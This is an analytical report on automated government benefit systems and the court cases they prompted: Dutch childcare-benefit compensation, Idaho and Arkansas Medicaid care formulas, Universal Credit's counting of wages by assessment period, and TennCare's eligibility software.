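The agency first ran a quick check and then a fuller assessment, in which a caseworker went through the records year by year and asked for the parent's own account. The quick check missed about 14,740 parents whom the fuller assessment recognised as victims, a third of all recognised victims. Parents also filed many of the 19,903 objections that the agency had received by the end of 2025. The agency fully upheld 21% of the objections it decided and partly upheld another 16%.

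The agency may also have compensated parents who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*, whose seven sources said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, their compensation would total at least €600 million. According to *NRC*, senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

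Part of the dispute concerns the burden of proof. If the authority could not show that it had written to a parent before stopping her benefit, the agency could treat this as a sign that nobody had assessed her individually. Records of letters sent have since become available. Palmen, now the state secretary responsible for compensation, called *NRC*'s account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied.

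Her argument shows that the records alone cannot prove *NRC*'s figure, but the figure may still be right. Palmen refuses to reassess the cases because that would cause delays and renew parents' uncertainty, and the government will not reclaim any money. That choice is defensible given the authority's earlier conduct, but it leaves the number of mistaken awards unknown.

Parents whose losses exceeded the standard award can claim more, and these claims are now the main bottleneck. The Ministerie van Financiën had received just over 20,000 by June 1, 2026, and expected about 26,000. The committee that originally assessed actual losses would have needed another 10 to 20 years, so the government is moving parents to two faster routes. The first, MijnHerstel, mostly uses fixed amounts for particular kinds of harm. By July it had dealt with just over 500 parents, of whom about 75 had signed a settlement.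 A foundation called SGH runs the second and was handling about 7,250 claims.

The government wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. In September, Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that SGH was completing about 300 claims a month but needed to complete at least 675. At that rate, the claims it held in July would take two years.

Parents can also ask for an individual calculation if the fixed amounts are too low. They must then show that the benefit problems plausibly caused their loss and how large it was, which may mean finding medical bills or business accounts from a decade ago.

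Palmen conceded that the compensation scheme had itself broken the law because it could not handle so many parents on time. Agencies that miss a deadline for a decision can owe the applicant a penalty, but on June 3, 2026, the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. In October the government proposed a bill that would set out more clearly the steps, deadlines and support for parents and municipalities, as Enneking (2026) explains in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*.

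The courts are still deciding who counts as a victim. On November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one mother from whom the authority had reclaimed large sums over eight years. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the state argued that it had already paid the children an allowance under a separate scheme. The court found that the authority should have foreseen the family's severe hardship and considered the children's interests. It stressed that the case was exceptional and that the state was not therefore liable to every affected child. The court has not yet set the amount of compensation and urged the two sides to settle. On December 3, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, asked the government about the ruling on behalf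 of three parties in parliament.

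## Care hours set by formula in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho and Arkansas used formulas to decide how much care disabled people could get at home. Unlike the Dutch tax authority and Michigan's unemployment agency, neither state accused people of cheating. Idaho's formula set a yearly budget, and Arkansas's set weekly hours. When the states changed their methods, a person's care could fall sharply even though her condition was the same.

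Both programs are part of Medicaid, the American health insurance program for people with low incomes, which the federal government and the states fund together. Participants are disabled enough to qualify for care in an institution, and the programs pay for help that lets them live at home instead.

### How Idaho calculated a budget

The Idaho case takes its name from K.W., a 30-year-old man with severe epilepsy. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Class action complaint*, assessors put his functional age at 15 months, and his doctors thought he needed monitoring around the clock. Judge B. Lynn Winmill describes how the state calculated budgets in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016):

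1. An assessor working for a contractor visited the participant, usually with a guardian or relative, and checked any medical records.
2. The assessor filled in a six-page inventory of needs by hand and typed the answers into a computer form. For toileting, the choices were independent, supervision, assistance and total support.
3. The software started from a fixed sum, the constant, and added or subtracted a dollar amount for each answer.
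4. The total became the participant's budget for the year, and the software put it in a letter.
5. The participant drew up a plan of services that cost no more than the budget.

The dollar amounts came from a regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best reproduce known results. Here the known results were what Medicaid had paid for participants' care in earlier years. The formula had this form:

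budget = constant + amount for answer 1 + amount for answer 2 + …

For K.C., another plaintiff, the constant in 2011–12 was $24,476.75. Her age subtracted $3,190.68 and her living situation added $8,881.87, for a total of $30,167.94 before the software counted her other answers.

A budget calculated this way is a prediction of what care usually costs for people with the same answers. Someone who needs more care than most of that group, perhaps because two conditions make each other worse, gets roughly the group's average. Even a well-made formula will give some people too little, so a state that uses one needs a way to raise individual budgets.

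The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare changed the formula in July 2011. Smith (2015), in the appeal ruling *K.W. v. Armstrong*, called a number of the changes "dramatic". The constant fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The department also changed the other weights and began to count a person's living situation, so not every budget fell by $30,000. But it stopped counting some needs, including help with mobility, so two people whose other answers matched would now get the same budget even if one of them could not get out of a chair alone. The plaintiffs alleged cuts of up to 42%.

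### The trade-secret claim and the discarded records

According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs, the department at first refused to disclose the formula and claimed that the reasons for the cuts were "trade secrets". A trade secret is normally information that gives a business an advantage because its competitors do not have it. The department had built the formula from its own records to run a public program, so it had no obvious competitors.

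A 2012 injunction barred the department from cutting the plaintiffs' budgets until it let them copy specified documents underlying the calculations. In a later partial settlement, the department agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its past, present and future budget formulas.

The plaintiffs' lawyers and their expert could then examine how the department had built the formula. Much of the most damaging evidence came from the department's own analyst, Derrick Snow, whom the lawyers questioned under oath. The department started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010, but most of them were unusable.

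| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Records at the start | 3,512 |
| Plainly wrong | About 1,300 |
| Medicaid number matched nothing in the department's systems | 643 |
| Incomplete or unbelievable information, such as a budget of $24 million | Over 18% of the remainder |
| Obviously incomplete totals for paid claims | 243 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Used to build the formula | 733 |

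The department lost 79% of its original sample of 3,512 records. Winmill put the loss at 66%, but that figure fits only if the first 1,300 records the department discarded are left out of the sample. The department did not check at the time why the software had rejected the last 265 records. A later analysis found that they lacked crucial assessment data.

The department replied that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. A random sample of that size can represent a few thousand people quite well, but this sample was not random. Snow found substantially too few records from the region around Caldwell, which he attributed to a change in record-keeping there. If care cost more in that region than elsewhere, the formula would tend to set budgets too low. Winmill added that so many known errors suggested others that nobody had found.

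The department's own staff thought the formula gave too little to some participants. Of the roughly 3,600 people in the program, Snow estimated that up to 10% (360 people) were affected, and Jean Christensen, a program manager, estimated about 15% (540 people). The true rate was unknown because the department had never checked how many participants had inadequate budgets. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. But one participant's unspent money does not cover another's shortfall, and Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics".

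The department also knew that it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. Christensen testified that the department had meant to test the formula regularly but had received legal advice to stop testing and improving it during the lawsuit.

### The 2015 ruling on notices

The department's 2011 letters gave each participant the new budget and mentioned an inventory of needs and a review of the case file, but did not explain why the budget had fallen. Twelve participants sued in January 2012, and within weeks Winmill ordered the department to restore their services. The two sides then agreed on an injunction that kept the earlier budgets in place until the court approved a better notice.

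The department's next draft came with a copy of each person's calculation and inventory. Winmill rejected it in August 2012 because it still did not explain what had changed. K.C. could have read every figure in her calculation without learning why her total was lower than the year before. In 2014 Winmill rejected another draft and extended the injunction to everyone in the program. The department appealed.

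The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the injunction in June 2015. The department had argued that a lower budget took nothing from anyone until the department refused a service. Judge Smith answered that the budget capped the services a person could plan, so a cut caused a loss immediately. It made no difference that the department recalculated budgets every year, because a state cannot shrink a right by pointing to its own procedures for reviewing it. The department also argued that people could win the money back on appeal. Smith thought it would be illogical for the existence of a hearing to deprive people of the notice they needed to prepare for it.

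The ruling came before a trial, so the court decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to win. The injunction applied only to future services because federal courts generally cannot order a state to pay for past losses. A participant who had gone without care in the autumn of 2011 received no compensation for those months. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* puts the restored assistance at about $30 million a year.

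### The 2016 ruling on the formula and the appeals

In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula itself violated due process, because it was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily. He also found that the appeal process was too weak to correct the errors. After that ruling, a clear letter was not enough to make a cut lawful.

An appeal went first to one of two program managers, who could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase, so Christensen decided what it meant. The department told people they had lost but not why. A hearing officer could later send the case back to the department but could not change the budget. Department staff had previously reconsidered the formula's results and raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, but the department had abolished this step.

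Participants also could not use the most important evidence. Assessors scored people's abilities and behaviour in a 20-page booklet, the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let participants look at their booklets but not copy them, and it kept the booklets out of hearings. The publisher had argued that copying would reduce its sales and help people learn which answers to give. Winmill weighed these interests under the *Mathews* test and sided with the participants. He thought most of the harm to the publisher could be avoided by giving participants only the scoring pages, under a protective order limiting how they could be used.

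Even with the booklet, few participants could have handled an appeal on their own. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for some of them, said that none of her clients could appeal without help and that most could not read the notice. Hearings usually lasted two to four hours, after many more hours of preparation. Of the participants, 859 had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. When a lawyer asked Christensen how the department made sure that appeals got filed for people with no family, guardian or willing volunteer, she replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

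Winmill gave the department 90 days to submit four plans:

- to let participants see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in an appeal;
- to find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut;
- to define "health and safety" and the evidence it required;
- to improve the formula and test it regularly.

The judge did not decide how much care anyone should get. The plaintiffs wanted him to rule that any cut to necessary services for budget reasons would unlawfully put them at risk of ending up in an institution. He refused, because the answer depended on each person's disability and on what other help was available. The department could still lawfully cut a person's budget if it used a reliable method and offered a real appeal.

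### The search for a replacement

The two sides settled, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised to develop a new way of setting budgets, aiming to finish in two years. Until then, each participant would keep the highest budget they had received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The state would also train representatives and pay them to help with appeals.

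The department chose another commercial assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale (SIS-A), as the basis for the new budgets. In late 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked to see its manual. The publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused to let participants see it "under any circumstances", although it sold the manual on its website.

The department asked the court to let it withhold the manual. It argued that its proposed notice was enough because each participant would get her rating on every item, the scoring key and the method of calculating the budget, which was far more than the 2011 letters had contained. Magistrate Judge Dale denied the request in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* in August 2023. The assessor had to rate, for example, how much support someone needed for "interacting with community members", and only the manual explained what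 to take into account. Without it, a participant who thought her rating was too low could not show that the assessor had applied the scale wrongly. Dale did not require the department to give the manual to everyone. She suggested disclosing it when a participant wanted to contest a cut, or providing independent assessors who had access to it and could testify for the participant.

The publisher had already declined to renew its Idaho contract, so the state could no longer use the assessment after June 2023. In March 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), the court let Dale's decision stand, giving participants the right to inspect how the assessment worked.

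The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) found the department in contempt for missing a June 2022 court deadline and still having no replacement. Winmill did not blame the department for choosing the SIS-A. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed the options, and apparently nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual. Asking the publisher about it before choosing the SIS-A might have saved years.

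The contempt finding concerned a different delay, the department's decision to postpone the new assessment until after March 2024. In 2021 Idaho had accepted federal pandemic money on condition that it maintain its existing services, and the federal Medicaid agency wanted it to run the old and new assessments side by side. The department didn't look for money to run both or ask the court for more time. Winmill called part of his decision a close call and ordered the department to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for another year of monitoring. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements of this kind.

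A court-appointed expert, Ruby Moore, has been helping the two sides since November 2024, and in September 2025 the state was still holding public sessions on how to select a new assessment. The participants' frozen budgets have protected them during these delays, but they also need providers willing to deliver the care. In 2022 Idaho raised the rates it pays providers, partly to prepare for the new system. Dailyfly's *Idaho governor approves $22M in Medicaid disability budget cuts* reports that the state has now withdrawn $21.8 million of that increase. The bill's fiscal note mentions as background that a court order in the case had stopped the new system. Supporters of the cut pointed out that rates would still be 33% higher than four years earlier, while one provider warned that some companies might close.

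### How Arkansas sorted people into groups

Until 2016 Arkansas had separate home-care programs for older people and for younger adults with physical disabilities. Nurses assessed participants and used their discretion to award up to about 48 hours of help a week in the first program and 56 in the second. In January 2016 the state merged the programs into ARChoices, which had about 8,800 participants, and replaced the nurses' discretion with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups.

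The nurse or other assessor now recorded a person's diagnoses and her answers to questions about her needs. The software used these to sort her into a group, and each group had a fixed number of hours. In Idaho every answer moved the budget up or down, whereas in Arkansas many answers might change nothing, but a single answer that moved a person into a different group could cut her care by many hours.

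Davis's *Judge: End care-hours setup* gives figures from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented people who had lost care. By November 2016, one person had qualified for the maximum of 81 hours a week and 158 people for 46 hours. Everyone else the state had assessed got 37 or fewer. To get more than 40 hours, a person had to meet special criteria, such as depending on a breathing machine or intravenous feeding.

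Suppose a woman needs help with washing, dressing and getting into bed, and her intravenous feeding puts her in a group that gets 46 hours of care. If she recovers enough to eat by mouth, or an assessor forgets to record the tube, one answer changes from yes to no and she gets at most 37 hours. She still needs the same help with everything else, and more help overall if somebody now has to feed her. A nurse with discretion could have taken that into account.

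As of May 2016, 47% of the people assessed under the Arkansas formula had lost hours, 43% had gained some and 10% had seen no change. If 47% of all 8,800 participants lost hours, that would be about 4,100 people, but the state had not yet assessed everyone. The people who later sued in state court alleged that their hours had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the state supreme court's ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

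### The case for consistent hours

Arkansas had a reasonable argument for taking the decision away from nurses. If one nurse would give a man 30 hours of care and another would give him 40, his care depends on which nurse visits. A fixed formula gives the same hours to everyone with the same assessment answers, and the state can predict the cost. The 43% who gained hours may include people whose nurses had given them too few.

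The federal government also wanted a formula. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, it had approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use "an objective tool". In June 2018 the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that George Failla, a federal Medicaid official, had told the state that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The federal government paid about 70% of the program's costs and could withhold the money.

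Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the case, replied that federal regulations did not require a formula. He noted that before 2016 the state had used an electronic assessment and still let nurses decide the hours. He also called the state's letter to Failla "very short and slanted".

The formula made only the last step consistent, because two assessors could still disagree about whether someone needed "supervision" or "assistance". Idaho's experience with the scoring booklet shows how much money can depend on such a judgment. A formula also treats people alike when their answers match, even if their needs differ in ways the form does not cover. A state could get most of the consistency it wants by starting from the formula's result and letting a nurse depart from it with written reasons. Idaho's staff had raised 62% of reconsidered budgets, which suggests that nurses would use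 this power often.

### What the Arkansas court orders achieved

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease, lost care hours in 2016 and went to federal court. Marshall's ruling, *Order*, concerned the notices of their cuts. A good notice would not have increased the hours assigned to Ledgerwood's group, though it could have shown him which answers had put him there.

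In January 2017 seven participants, including Ledgerwood, sued in state court on different grounds, arguing that Arkansas had adopted the formula unlawfully. Under the state's Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must publish a proposed rule at least 30 days in advance and let the public comment. In February the court stopped the state from using the formula to cut the seven plaintiffs' hours, though the formula still applied to everyone else. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order and ruled that the plaintiffs could challenge the formula without first going through the agency's own appeals.

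On May 14, 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled for the plaintiffs. The state had published a notice about the new program, but Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that the notice did not mention the change in how hours would be awarded. A letter had told participants that they would continue to get "the same services". Griffen barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule.

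The state adopted an emergency rule that same week. Arkansas law allows such a rule without public notice if there is "an imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare, or if federal law requires it. The department argued that Griffen's order had created the emergency by leaving it with no way to assess people. A panel of legislators approved the rule, and the formula was back in force on May 18. Griffen suspended the rule three days later and then found the department in contempt, calling its action "a manufactured emergency".

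The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in April 2019 by five votes to two. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the majority reasoned that Griffen had told the state to adopt a proper rule before using the formula and that the state "did just that". Even if he thought the emergency was not real, that was no basis for contempt. Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote in dissent that the department had offered no evidence of an emergency and had not shown, for instance, that it had asked the federal government about other methods. Failla's email supported the department on this point, but it arrived only after the contempt hearing.

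The ban protected people who already had care, but while it lasted the department stopped processing new applications, and by October 2018 almost 2,400 were waiting. De Liban thought nurses could have decided the applications, but the department thought this would breach its federal agreement.

By then the state had drafted a permanent rule, collected public comments and held five hearings. Griffen lifted the ban on October 8, less than five months after imposing it, and the state could use the same formula again.

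The plaintiffs' legal argument was powerful because it did not require them to prove that the formula was inaccurate, and one order covered all 8,800 participants. But the court had faulted only how Arkansas adopted the formula, so the state could fix the problem by asking the public for its views, without having to follow them. Idaho could not have fixed its formula this way, because Winmill had found the formula itself unreliable.

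Arkansas replaced Resource Utilization Groups with another method in January 2019, before the contempt ruling. The department and legislators chose to do this, since Griffen's order no longer barred the old formula. By April, Legal Aid had heard from about 30 people whom the state had removed from the program altogether because the new assessment found their needs either too slight or too great.

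### Cuts made during appeals

Ginger Elder sued the state in federal court in May 2019, and two other disabled participants joined her the following year. The state had cut or ended their care after a computerised assessment, even though all three had appealed immediately and asked for their benefits to continue. For several months they had no one to help them bathe, use the bathroom, get out of bed or cook.

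Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* describes the 2023 settlement. Each plaintiff received $120,000, and the remaining $100,000 went to legal fees and costs. The state also agreed to change its procedures for everyone in ARChoices. A person who appeals on time now keeps her care automatically unless she opts out, and she has 35 days to appeal instead of 30.

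Under the old arrangement, someone could appeal on time and still lose her care because she had not also asked to keep it. The automatic rule prevents this, whatever assessment the state uses. The department must also meet with Legal Aid at least quarterly and report how many people have appealed on time. A sudden rise in appeals could reveal a fault in the assessments while most of the people affected still have their care.

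## Universal Credit and TennCare: eligibility rules in software

Britain's Universal Credit cut some working mothers' benefits because its software correctly applied a badly designed rule. The software for TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, misapplied sound rules and ended the health coverage of people who qualified for it. Both governments built these systems to work out what people were entitled to, not to find fraud.

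### Two wages in one month

Universal Credit supports people of working age who have low incomes or no job. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes how the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calculates it. Each claimant has a monthly assessment period, which starts on the day of the month when she first claimed. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes them to the DWP. Software counts the wages received in the period and calculates the award, which the DWP pays within seven days of the period's end:

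award = maximum award − 63% × (wages received − work allowance)

The work allowance is the amount that a parent, or someone with limited capability for work, can earn before their Universal Credit falls. In 2018 it was £192 a month for a single parent who got help with housing costs.

Suppose a single mother claimed on the last day of a month, so each of her assessment periods starts on the last day of a month. Her maximum award is £950, and her employer pays her £800 on the last working day of the month. June 30, 2018, was a Saturday, so she got her June wage on Friday, June 29.

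| Assessment period in 2018 | Wages counted | Reduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 to May 30 | £800 | £383.04 | £566.96 |
| May 31 to June 29 | £1,600 | £887.04 | £62.96 |
| June 30 to July 30 | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |

The last two awards total £1,012.96, but they would have totalled £1,133.92 if the software had counted one wage in each period. She loses £120.96, 63% of the work allowance she could not use in the month without a wage. Four of her assessment periods in 2018 would have contained no wage, so she would have lost about £484 over the year.

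The timing also hurts her. The £62.96 arrives in early July, when her June wage has to last until July 31, so she has £863 for the month instead of £1,367. The £950 arrives in August, after July's rent is due.

Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and turned to a food bank. Universal Credit was supposed to encourage people to work and advance, but Claire Woods avoided jobs in the National Health Service because it paid on the last working day of the month. She took secretarial and waitressing jobs with different paydays instead, although she needed experience in the health service to become an occupational therapist.

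Barrett and another claimant asked their employers to change the pay date, but the employers refused. Closing the claim and starting again did not help either, because a new claim within six months kept the old assessment period.

### The cost of changing the software

Barrett, Woods, Danielle Johnson and Katie Stewart sought judicial review in 2018. The lower court held that the DWP had misread its regulations and could adjust for a wage that belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the regulations told the DWP to count wages when people received them, partly because an automated system needed simple inputs.

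In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers describes the double counting as an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design. But on the court's reading of the regulations, a clerk doing the calculation by hand would have had to reach the same result, so testing the software against the regulations would have found no error.

The women could therefore win only if it was irrational for the DWP to leave the regulations unchanged. This threshold is very high, because they had to show that no reasonable minister could have made the same choice. The DWP's lawyer accepted that the effect was arbitrary and served no policy purpose, but argued that other considerations outweighed the need to fix it.

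One of those considerations was the cost of changing the software. The DWP had spent £1.3 billion on the system by September 2018 and expected to spend another £1 billion. One official said that enabling the software to alter assessment periods would require a complete rebuild, costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another put the minimum cost of solving the problem at about £7.35 million, excluding savings lost through delay. Correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half.

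Lady Justice Rose, who wrote the main judgment, did not accept that the software could not be changed. Weekends and bank holidays are known years in advance. A program could check for a claimant whose payday fell at the end of her assessment period and who had received two roughly equal wages, then move one of them into the next period. Rose acknowledged that this might not work every time, but said the DWP could not reject a useful repair because it was imperfect. The DWP had already made many changes to the regulations "without fatally upsetting the computer". Officials had told a minister in 2012 that software might flag large changes in earnings for investigation.

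The tax authority had told employers to report the contractual payday when they paid early because of a weekend or holiday. Following that guidance would have prevented the problem for people whose contracts named the last day of the month, but perhaps not for those whose contracts named the last working day.

The evidence suggested that the problem might affect 85,000 claimants. If only a quarter of them lost £484 a year, their combined annual loss would be about £10.3 million, more than the DWP's lowest estimate for the repair. The true cost of the repair may have been much higher, but claimants were losing money while the software was left alone.

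On June 22, 2020, all three judges held that the refusal to fix the problem was irrational, but they left the DWP to choose the solution. New regulations took effect on November 16 that year, according to JUSTICE.

The *Johnson* ruling did not automatically correct every earlier award. In four decisions in 2020, the DWP awarded one claimant nothing because it had counted two months' salary together. A tribunal held that *Johnson*, which had condemned this method, could not help with her appeal. She appealed again, and in *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* an Upper Tribunal judge set aside all four decisions as unlawful and sent them back to the DWP.

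### Why the challenge over four-weekly pay failed

Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week caring for her grandmother, at the legal minimum of £8.21 an hour. Her benefits were subject to a cap of £1,666.67 a month. The cap did not apply in any assessment period in which she received at least the monthly equivalent of 16 hours a week at the minimum wage:

£8.21 × 16 × 52 ÷ 12 = £569.23.

But her employer paid her every four weeks:

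£8.21 × 16 × 4 = £525.44.

She therefore missed the threshold by £43.79 in 11 of the year's 12 assessment periods and lost about £490 each time. Two paydays fell in the remaining period, so the cap did not apply. Over the year she lost about £5,390, roughly 11 times the loss in the earlier example.

A High Court judge followed *Johnson* and ruled for the claimant in July 2020. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021). Lord Justice Underhill, who had also sat in *Johnson*, called the similarity between the cases "superficial".

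The *Johnson* claimants had monthly salaries, which suited a monthly benefit, but weekends occasionally pushed a payment into the wrong period. Moving that payment back did not disrupt the scheme. Pantellerisco's pay cycle never matched the calendar month, which the government had deliberately chosen as the basis for the scheme.

Her lawyer suggested using hours worked instead of wages received, but the government had abandoned an hours test when it created Universal Credit. The DWP could also have counted wages she had earned but not yet been paid. That would have departed from the rule of counting only money actually received, and the DWP warned of complications for people with changing hours or several jobs. Underhill considered this a real risk. He also gave weight to Parliament's approval of the regulations and noted that nobody had established a straightforward solution.

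The High Court judge had thought the technical problem was largely solved because employers already reported how often they paid each worker. Underhill replied that knowing the pay cycle did not settle how to treat money a worker had not yet received.

For someone with steady hours, the DWP could convert four-weekly pay to a monthly figure by multiplying it by 13 and dividing by 12. Pantellerisco's £525.44 would then become £569.23, exactly the threshold. But this is income averaging, and it could credit someone with wages she never earned if her hours fell. The DWP would have needed a way to identify steady workers and correct mistakes, which would have been harder than moving a payment by a day, though probably not impossible.

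The court decided between the two groups by asking how far a repair would depart from choices the government was entitled to make, not by comparing the size of their losses. That is a defensible limit on judicial review, but it left the person with the larger loss without a remedy. Pantellerisco later escaped the cap by finding another job that paid monthly, with the same hours and hourly wage.

It is unclear how many others were in her position. About 124,000 parents worked 16 hours a week at or below the minimum wage, and 14.5% of surveyed employers paid at least some staff every four weeks, but nobody knew how many of those parents were paid that way. In the Upper Tribunal's *Secretary of State for Work & Pensions v SM*, another claimant's appeal was put on hold until the ruling and then failed.

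### How TennCare's software missed people who qualified

TennCare covered about 1.7 million people in April 2023. People qualify through dozens of categories, including ones for children, pregnant women and disabled adults, with different rules for counting income. Someone who no longer fits one category may fit another, so the state has to consider every category before ending that person's coverage.

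Deloitte, the firm that later reviewed Australia's compliance software, designed and built the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System. A TennCare official, Kimberly Hagan, had the final say on its design. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee described what happened after the system launched in 2019.

The new system had advantages over its predecessors, which could not make automated decisions. It could approve many applications and renewals overnight. Before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 100,000 annual renewals a month and another 200,000 checks prompted by new information.

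Some of the worst errors affected people who had once received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit that brings automatic Medicaid coverage. Two eligibility categories let some of them keep Medicaid after they lose SSI. The Disabled Adult Child category is for people who became disabled before age 22 and lost SSI because they began to receive Social Security on a parent's record, or because those payments rose. The state does not count their Social Security income when it decides whether they qualify. For the "Pickle" category, named after an amendment to federal law, the state leaves out only the cost-of-living increases since the person lost SSI.

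Suppose a man gets $1,300 a month from Social Security, including $200 from such increases, and the income limit is $914.

| Category | Income counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | $1,300 − $200 = $1,100 | Not eligible |
| Disabled Adult Child | $0 | Eligible |

Michael Hill belonged in the Disabled Adult Child category, but when TennCare transferred his records in January 2019, the system put him in the Pickle category. It determined that his income was too high and began to end his coverage without detecting that he qualified as a Disabled Adult Child. His sister and lawyers from the Tennessee Justice Center appealed repeatedly before TennCare put him in the right category in April 2020.

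For several months, the software did not reliably load the data that should have prompted a check for these categories. Until 2020, staff had to search for some of that data themselves, and they did not always do so.

Other people lost coverage because of errors in household records. DiJuana Davis's family had the same case number in the old system as another family, so TennCare merged the two and sent her letters to the wrong address. When she did not reply, the software ended coverage for her and her five children. A call-centre worker told her, wrongly, that all she could do was apply again.

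TennCare restored the family's coverage after about seven weeks and backdated it. But Davis had already missed an operation that TennCare had approved. She was pregnant by the time she could reschedule it, and she suffered complications that the operation would have prevented. TennCare could not tell which other families it had misclassified, and it relied on them to appeal or reapply.

Another defect withheld transitional coverage from children even when the software granted it to their parents. Staff also made mistakes. In 2023 an employee did not find Patrick Guyton's category in the usual place on the screen and failed to look elsewhere.

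### Notices that concealed the error

Every TennCare termination notice stated that the agency had considered the person for "different kinds of coverage". This was untrue for people whose categories the software had missed. Hill's sister read the statement and believed TennCare had already considered him for the category he belonged in.

Guyton's notice gave $914 as the monthly income limit for his kind of Medicaid and suggested that he could ask for a hearing if his income was lower. His income was higher, but that limit did not apply to the categories he qualified for. Someone in his position who trusted the notice would not have asked for a hearing.

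Until December 2022, TennCare's termination notices cited a 95-page set of rules instead of the rule behind the decision. More than 179,000 people received such a notice. Hagan admitted that federal law required a specific citation. TennCare used the general citation while it was rewriting its rules, then kept it for over three years after finishing them because it gave other system changes priority. Like the DWP, it treated the difficulty of changing software as a reason to let claimants bear the consequences of the fault.

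TennCare also left out two facts that could have saved people's coverage. People who sent missing documents within 90 days of termination could have their coverage restored and backdated, and people who appealed late could ask TennCare to accept the appeal for good cause. TennCare feared that people would delay if they knew this, but offered no persuasive evidence that they would. Its lawyers approved about 95% of the good-cause requests that reached them between April and December 2023.

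An appeal did not guarantee a hearing. A TennCare lawyer first decided whether the person appealing had raised a "valid factual dispute", meaning one that would change the result if she was right. If the lawyer decided she had not, TennCare asked her to explain what mistake she thought it had made, and closed the appeal if her answer was unsatisfactory.

Carlissa Caudill, who had advanced lung disease, still received SSI and so qualified automatically for TennCare, but the software had not recognised this. TennCare's questionnaire did not ask about SSI, so she could not have known to mention it. TennCare closed her appeal and ended her coverage. She avoided treatment for two months, until her lawyers pointed out the SSI payments and TennCare checked them.

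The court had figures for appeals filed on time between March 2019 and October 2022.

| What happened to the appeal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TennCare resolved it in the person's favour without a hearing | 74,629 | 84.2% |
| It went to a hearing | 6,706 | 7.6% |
| The person withdrew it | 1,502 | 1.7% |
| None of these | 5,767 | 6.5% |
| Total | 88,604 | 100% |

The 84% covers only people who appealed, and some of them may have won by sending documents that TennCare had lacked. Even so, the figure should have alarmed the agency. The 5,767 people in the last row had appealed on time and got neither a hearing nor what they had asked for. Almost half of the hearings held took place more than 90 days after the appeal.

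### The Tennessee ruling and its remedy

Thirty-five children and adults had brought the class action, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*. On August 26, 2024, after a five-day trial, the court ruled that TennCare had violated three sources of law:

- The Medicaid Act: TennCare cited the 95-page rulebook in its notices and used the "valid factual dispute" policy to deny people hearings.
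- Due process: the same practices were unconstitutional, as were the omissions about late documents and late appeals. TennCare had also refused to accept "I never got the notice" as good cause.
- The Americans with Disabilities Act: the categories that the software failed to consider included some for disabled people.

The plaintiffs won only part of their case, failing to prove that TennCare had no system for accommodating disabled people. Yet the official in charge of accommodation requests had not granted one for an eligibility review since at least 2020, and her testimony gave the judge "grave concerns" about TennCare's commitment to such accommodations. He also excluded the plaintiffs' expert, who had studied cases their lawyers chose instead of a random sample.

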